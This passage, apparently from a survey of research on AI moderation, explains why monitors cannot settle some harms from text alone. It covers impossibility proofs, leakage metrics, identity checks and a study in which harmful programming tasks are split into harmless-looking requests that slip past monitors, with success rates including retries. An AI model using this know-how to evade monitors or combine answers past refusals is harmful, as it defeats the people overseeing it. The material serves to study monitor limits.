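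Operators can store less data. The buffer keeps only 30 prompts per user, but it selects the most suspicious ones, which may also be the most private. Summaries are shorter than the originals but can reveal just as much, so Anthropic applies the same access rules to both. Sumers and colleagues also reject having people read random samples of unflagged traffic, partly to protect users' privacy. Without those samples, it is harder to estimate how many cases the monitor misses.

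Linking accounts requires still more information about the people behind them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stricter identity or payment checks, which would make it more expensive to keep opening new accounts. Sun and colleagues note that such checks reduce users' privacy and exclude people who cannot or will not prove who they are.

Deleting old records limits the damage from a leak, but the early requests in a slow task may then be gone before the later ones arrive. Deleting only the least suspicious requests protects more people, and the monitor can still catch a harmful task if each part looks slightly suspicious. In pure composed harm, the parts look like ordinary requests, so an operator has to keep ordinary requests too in order to catch it.

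## What can no monitor settle from text alone?

A complete record of every request does not show what people later do with the answers. Several papers prove that some verdicts depend on facts of this kind, so a monitor cannot reach those verdicts just by reading the text more carefully. The proofs rest on different assumptions, and some rule out less than the papers' titles suggest.

### What the recipient can do with a text

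A text that is harmless to most readers can be harmful when the reader knows how to turn it into something else. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) base an impossibility proof on this. They assume that a model can apply any reversible transformation a user asks for, and that the monitor doesn't know which transformations the user can undo. They also require the monitor to treat a disguised harmful text as harmful whenever its recipient can recover the original.

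For any harmless text and any harmful one, some reversible rule turns the harmful text into the harmless one, because a rule can pair up texts in any way. The recipient might know that rule, so the monitor has to treat the harmless text as harmful too. The same argument applies to every harmless text, so the monitor must either block everything or allow everything.

A user might know how to transform a text into a harmful one, but that doesn't mean a monitor has to treat the text as harmful. A monitor can work with probabilities, and hardly any film reviews are disguised versions of something else. A rule invented afterwards to turn one particular review into a harmful text would also have to contain most of the harmful text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real user would need a transformation that works without advance knowledge of the model's output. Their strict result also covers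 only monitors that read the output alone, whereas an exchange classifier also reads the user's messages, where the user may ask for the transformation.

A separate argument about decomposition applies even to monitors that only look for fixed patterns. Decomposition works only if the user knows how the parts fit together. At the extreme, anyone can assemble a harmful text from single letters, but a person who knows which letters to use already has the text. One complete protection would be to approve every possible input and output in advance and check all their combinations. The model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and the checking could require an infeasible amount of computation.

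### Measuring what the answers give away

If harm can build up over many harmless answers, a yes-or-no verdict on each one measures the wrong thing. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure instead how much closer the answers bring someone to a forbidden conclusion. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the person gives to the correct answer to a harmful question beforehand, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. Then

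leakage = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

A rise from 10% to 90% counts as a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.02 because the person still doesn't know the answer. If a question has several harmful answers, the leakage is the sum over all of them.

In one test, a small model tried to answer biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flags as unsafe. It sent a larger model several narrower questions, and Llama Guard 3 checked both the prompts and the answers. An attempt typically took six exchanges, of which the guard flagged on average between 0.03 and 0.34. This method leaked more information than a conventional attack, which tries to force a forbidden answer, and the difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons.

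A monitor could promise to keep the expected leakage from any single answer below a limit ε. Over *k* answers in separate conversations, the total is then at most *k*ε, plus a term for dependence between the answers, which is zero in simple cases. One way to keep the promise is to replace answers with blanks at random and let through only a fraction

*t* = ε / (largest expected leakage from a single answer),

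or all of them if this is above 1. Honest users then get the fraction *t* of the benefit they had before. Suppose the worst single answer leaks 1.98, and the operator wants at most 0.2 to leak over 20 independent answers. Each answer may leak 0.01, so *t* is about 0.5%, and an honest user gets one answer in 200.

A cleverer mechanism can do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for all of them:

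usefulness ≤ ε + *H* + *J*.

Usefulness is the information an honest user gains about their own question. *H* is the uncertainty left about that question once the harmful question is answered, and *J* is the information the response gives about harmless answers to the harmful question. The limit uses whichever harmful question and prior beliefs make *H* + *J* smallest. A toxicologist may need the same fact as a poisoner, in which case *H* is close to zero and a safe monitor can let through very little of what the toxicologist needs. Someone asking about camera work loses almost nothing. The trade-off is therefore severe only where honest and harmful questions overlap. Nobody can calculate the trade-off exactly for a real service, because the guarantee covers the worst combination of questions and prior beliefs.

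### Filters that compute less than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether a filter can always detect harm with a reasonable amount of computation. Their main proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message until a computer has carried out a set number of steps in sequence, so extra processors don't help. The classic version relies on repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, and the assumption is that nobody else can. Quantum computers could break this version, but newer ones may resist them.

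For prompts, Ball and colleagues construct a model that can solve the puzzle and show that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish a prompt that hides a harmful request from an innocent one. Their result for outputs covers filters that use more computation than the model, within practical limits. For any model, they construct another whose outputs have harmful consequences but that no such filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. The construction uses the exception to the square root law, in which a payload leaves the distribution of the model's text unchanged.

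Ball and colleagues prove that unfilterable models exist, but not that today's chatbots are among them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as covering every filtered model. Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of their constructed model contrived, but add that contrived flaws have caused real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. According to Quanta, other researchers have since got past the filters of several commercial chatbots, because those filters were weaker than the models behind them.

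The output theorem is further from ordinary moderation because it defines harm by a computation that neither a practical filter nor an ordinary reader could do. That definition reasonably fits text whose harm appears only when someone acts on it, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. It is a poor fit for a threat or a spoiler, and they note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

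Both theorems concern filters outside the model. A model that obeys a hidden request has to recover it first, so a probe might find evidence in the activations that a prompt filter can't access. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also criticises external guards because they can't observe what happens inside the model. Neither theorem rules out probes or shows that they would work.

### Identical requests, different outcomes

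A probe can't help determine who will combine the answers. Sun and colleagues study a service that can connect some of a person's requests, for instance through an account, but the person may also use identities that the service can't connect.

Suppose one account asks a chatbot whether the killer in a detective film is left-handed, and another asks which hand the gardener writes with. If the same person sent both questions, that person knows who the murderer is, but if two strangers sent them, neither does. The accounts, wording, timing and order are the same in both cases, so a monitor can't use them to tell which happened.

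The monitor has the same information in both worlds when the first question arrives, so it makes the same decision in both. (If it makes random choices, assume it draws the same random numbers.) Its records are therefore still identical when the second question arrives, and so on for every later question. So it has to either let the spoiler out in one world or refuse a stranger's harmless question in the other.

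This holds even for an ideal monitor with the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each request would provide. The service computes draft answers, classifier scores and activations from the same requests, so they add no information about who shares the answers.

#### The price of blocking anyway

A monitor can still stop a split task by refusing some honest users. It needs to block only one necessary piece, so the cheapest method is to pick the piece that the fewest honest users want and refuse everyone who asks for it. Let *d* be the share of honest requests for such pieces that the monitor would have to refuse to stop every task, and β the share it is allowed to refuse. If nothing visible distinguishes the attacker from the honest users, and each has one attempt, the least protected task still succeeds with a probability of at least

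1 − β / *d*,

or zero if β is larger than *d*. In Sun and colleagues' data, *d* is 17.54%, so a 1% limit on refusals leaves a success rate of about 94%.

A monitor can stop attacks while refusing far fewer honest requests if it can recognise groups of honest users. If the honest requests for a piece come repeatedly from the same few organisations and the attacker uses a new identity, the monitor can refuse that piece to anyone unfamiliar. Each organisation then loses only its first request. In the most favourable arrangement of the same data, this stops every attack and refuses about 0.8% of the honest requests. Sun and colleagues assigned honest users to groups at random in 800 ways, and with a 1% limit, the median success rate was 80%.

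Retries remove most of this advantage. Each decision tells the attacker what passes, but nobody tells the monitor whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a stranger. To stop a task, the monitor has to refuse all *R* attempts at a piece, and honest users who try again get the same treatment. The lowest achievable success rate becomes

1 − β / (*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)β)).

In the favourable arrangement with a 1% limit, it rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

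#### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested working monitors on 91 harmful programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused each task when asked directly. A local model without safeguards couldn't complete the tasks alone, but it could when given the answers to a total of 365 separate requests. The team matched those requests with 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. They allowed monitors to refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

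The table gives results for the 21 tasks in the main evaluation, with one attempt per request.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Language model reading a summary of the history | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Record of pieces, identified by similarity | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Record of pieces, identified exactly, for each visible group | 100% | 0% |
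| Record of pieces, identified exactly, for all users together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knows who shares the answers | 0% | 0% |

The study compared ten policies, including one with no monitor and one that used the exact record. The latter is a reference point, since no service has that information. None of the ten stopped the attacks within both limits. On 11 groups of tasks that the monitors had not seen in training, and with many matched requests, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them succeed after one retry.

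The monitors had more trouble telling attackers from honest users than understanding their requests. Five of the eight working monitors separated requests for the relevant functions from unrelated traffic with an AUC between 0.969 and 0.989. But the policies within the limits did not reliably refuse attackers more often than honest users who wanted the same function.

That failure results partly from the test's design. The researchers rotated the attacker's role among requests for the same function, so the wording could not reveal which request was the attacker's. They did this because they assumed an attacker can choose any wording an honest user might choose, but real attackers may be less careful. They also controlled how many honest users wanted each function. When there was only one matched honest request for every attack request, attacks on unfamiliar tasks succeeded against the monitor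 that reads a summary 40% of the time on the first attempt and 84% after five.

The 1% limit is also a choice about who is affected by refusals. If one request in 1,000 asks for one of these functions, refusing 22.3% of those requests affects only about 0.02% of all traffic, which many services could accept. But nearly all the refusals would fall on people with an honest need for those functions. A real monitor would also make further mistakes because it can't identify every function exactly.

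### Worst cases and average rates

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce every possible text, an error-free monitor exists only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. No algorithm can do this for a rule against programs that would take a harmful action when run, so every monitor for that rule is wrong about infinitely many texts. The proof doesn't show how often a monitor will fail.

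A monitor's average error can still be tiny. For any fixed distribution of outputs, a finite list of texts covers 99.9% of what the model writes. A monitor that passes only the permitted texts on this list never releases a forbidden one and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Nobody has a general method for compiling such a list, but its existence shows that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use.

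Attackers don't choose texts at random, though. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and half of those attempts succeed, a service with a million uses releases 50 harmful outputs, even if its average error is very low. This reply also works less well against Sun and colleagues, who calculate success rates directly. An operator who doubts their figures has to question their assumptions about retries, identities and demand from honest users.

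Some narrow rules, such as a ban on a known list of strings, are easy to enforce, but few moderation rules can be reduced to such a list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that blocked any response containing a secret from a known list. The filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed.

Evasion also takes effort and can make answers worse, as the tests on difficult science questions showed. Sun and colleagues screened 491 tasks, and the separate answers worked and fitted together in only 262. The other 47% failed with no monitor in place, and the success rates in the table exclude them. The researchers used one plan per task and tried each request once, so a more persistent attacker would probably complete more tasks.

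Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every possible prompt. According to NIST, he recommends constantly testing and updating them until finding a new weakness takes more resources than attackers have, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

### Evidence from outside the text

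The argument about identical requests does not apply if a service has independent evidence of who is asking, or some control over what happens to the answers. Honest users lose some access or privacy with each kind of evidence.

#### Verified identity

Identity checks link one person's requests and make new identities harder to obtain, which also limits retries. OpenAI uses them in Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, where approved users get fewer refusals. The checks include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18, doesn't offer the programme in every region, and doesn't let its support staff override a failed verification.

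Any identity check reduces privacy, and these rules can also exclude honest people because of their age, income or country. The checks still don't reveal whether two verified people are sharing answers.

#### Authorisation for sensitive work

Testing a company's computer security may be a legitimate job or a crime, depending on whether the company agreed to it. A request for help can look the same either way, and anyone can claim to have permission. Daybreak users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. OpenAI ties an organisation's access to the workspace and project named in its approval, and forbids extending it to outside customers.

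If most honest specialists use an authorised channel, a service can also refuse more of the same requests elsewhere while turning away fewer people with a real need. Specialists without approval, such as students and independent researchers, are then refused more often. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that its safeguards may affect legitimate security work while the company adjusts its classifiers. Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners for defensive work, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

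Approved users may also have to accept more monitoring. TechRound reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive access for customers whose data it does not retain, and for developers on outside platforms, where it sees less of how its models are used. A security firm with confidential clients may then have to choose between keeping its data private and using the more capable tool.

#### Control over how outputs are used

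A monitor can sometimes enforce rules about actions without error, even when it cannot do so for rules about text. Suppose a program written by an AI model runs in an environment where a monitor sees each action before it happens. If the rule is a list of forbidden actions, the monitor can stop the program just before it takes one, and never has to stop a program that obeys the rule. Amer and colleagues prove that this works even though no monitor could always predict a program's behaviour from its code.

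The guarantee requires that someone can list the harmful actions and that the program can't get around the monitor. It fails when the action is ordinary but the content is harmful, as when a program writes a harmful text to a file, because the monitor then has to judge text again. The monitor also can't control a person who reads an answer and acts on it somewhere else.

This control restricts honest users to approved environments and tools, so they may not be able to work offline or move a program to their own computer. Whoever runs the monitor can also see what the program does, including which private files it opens.
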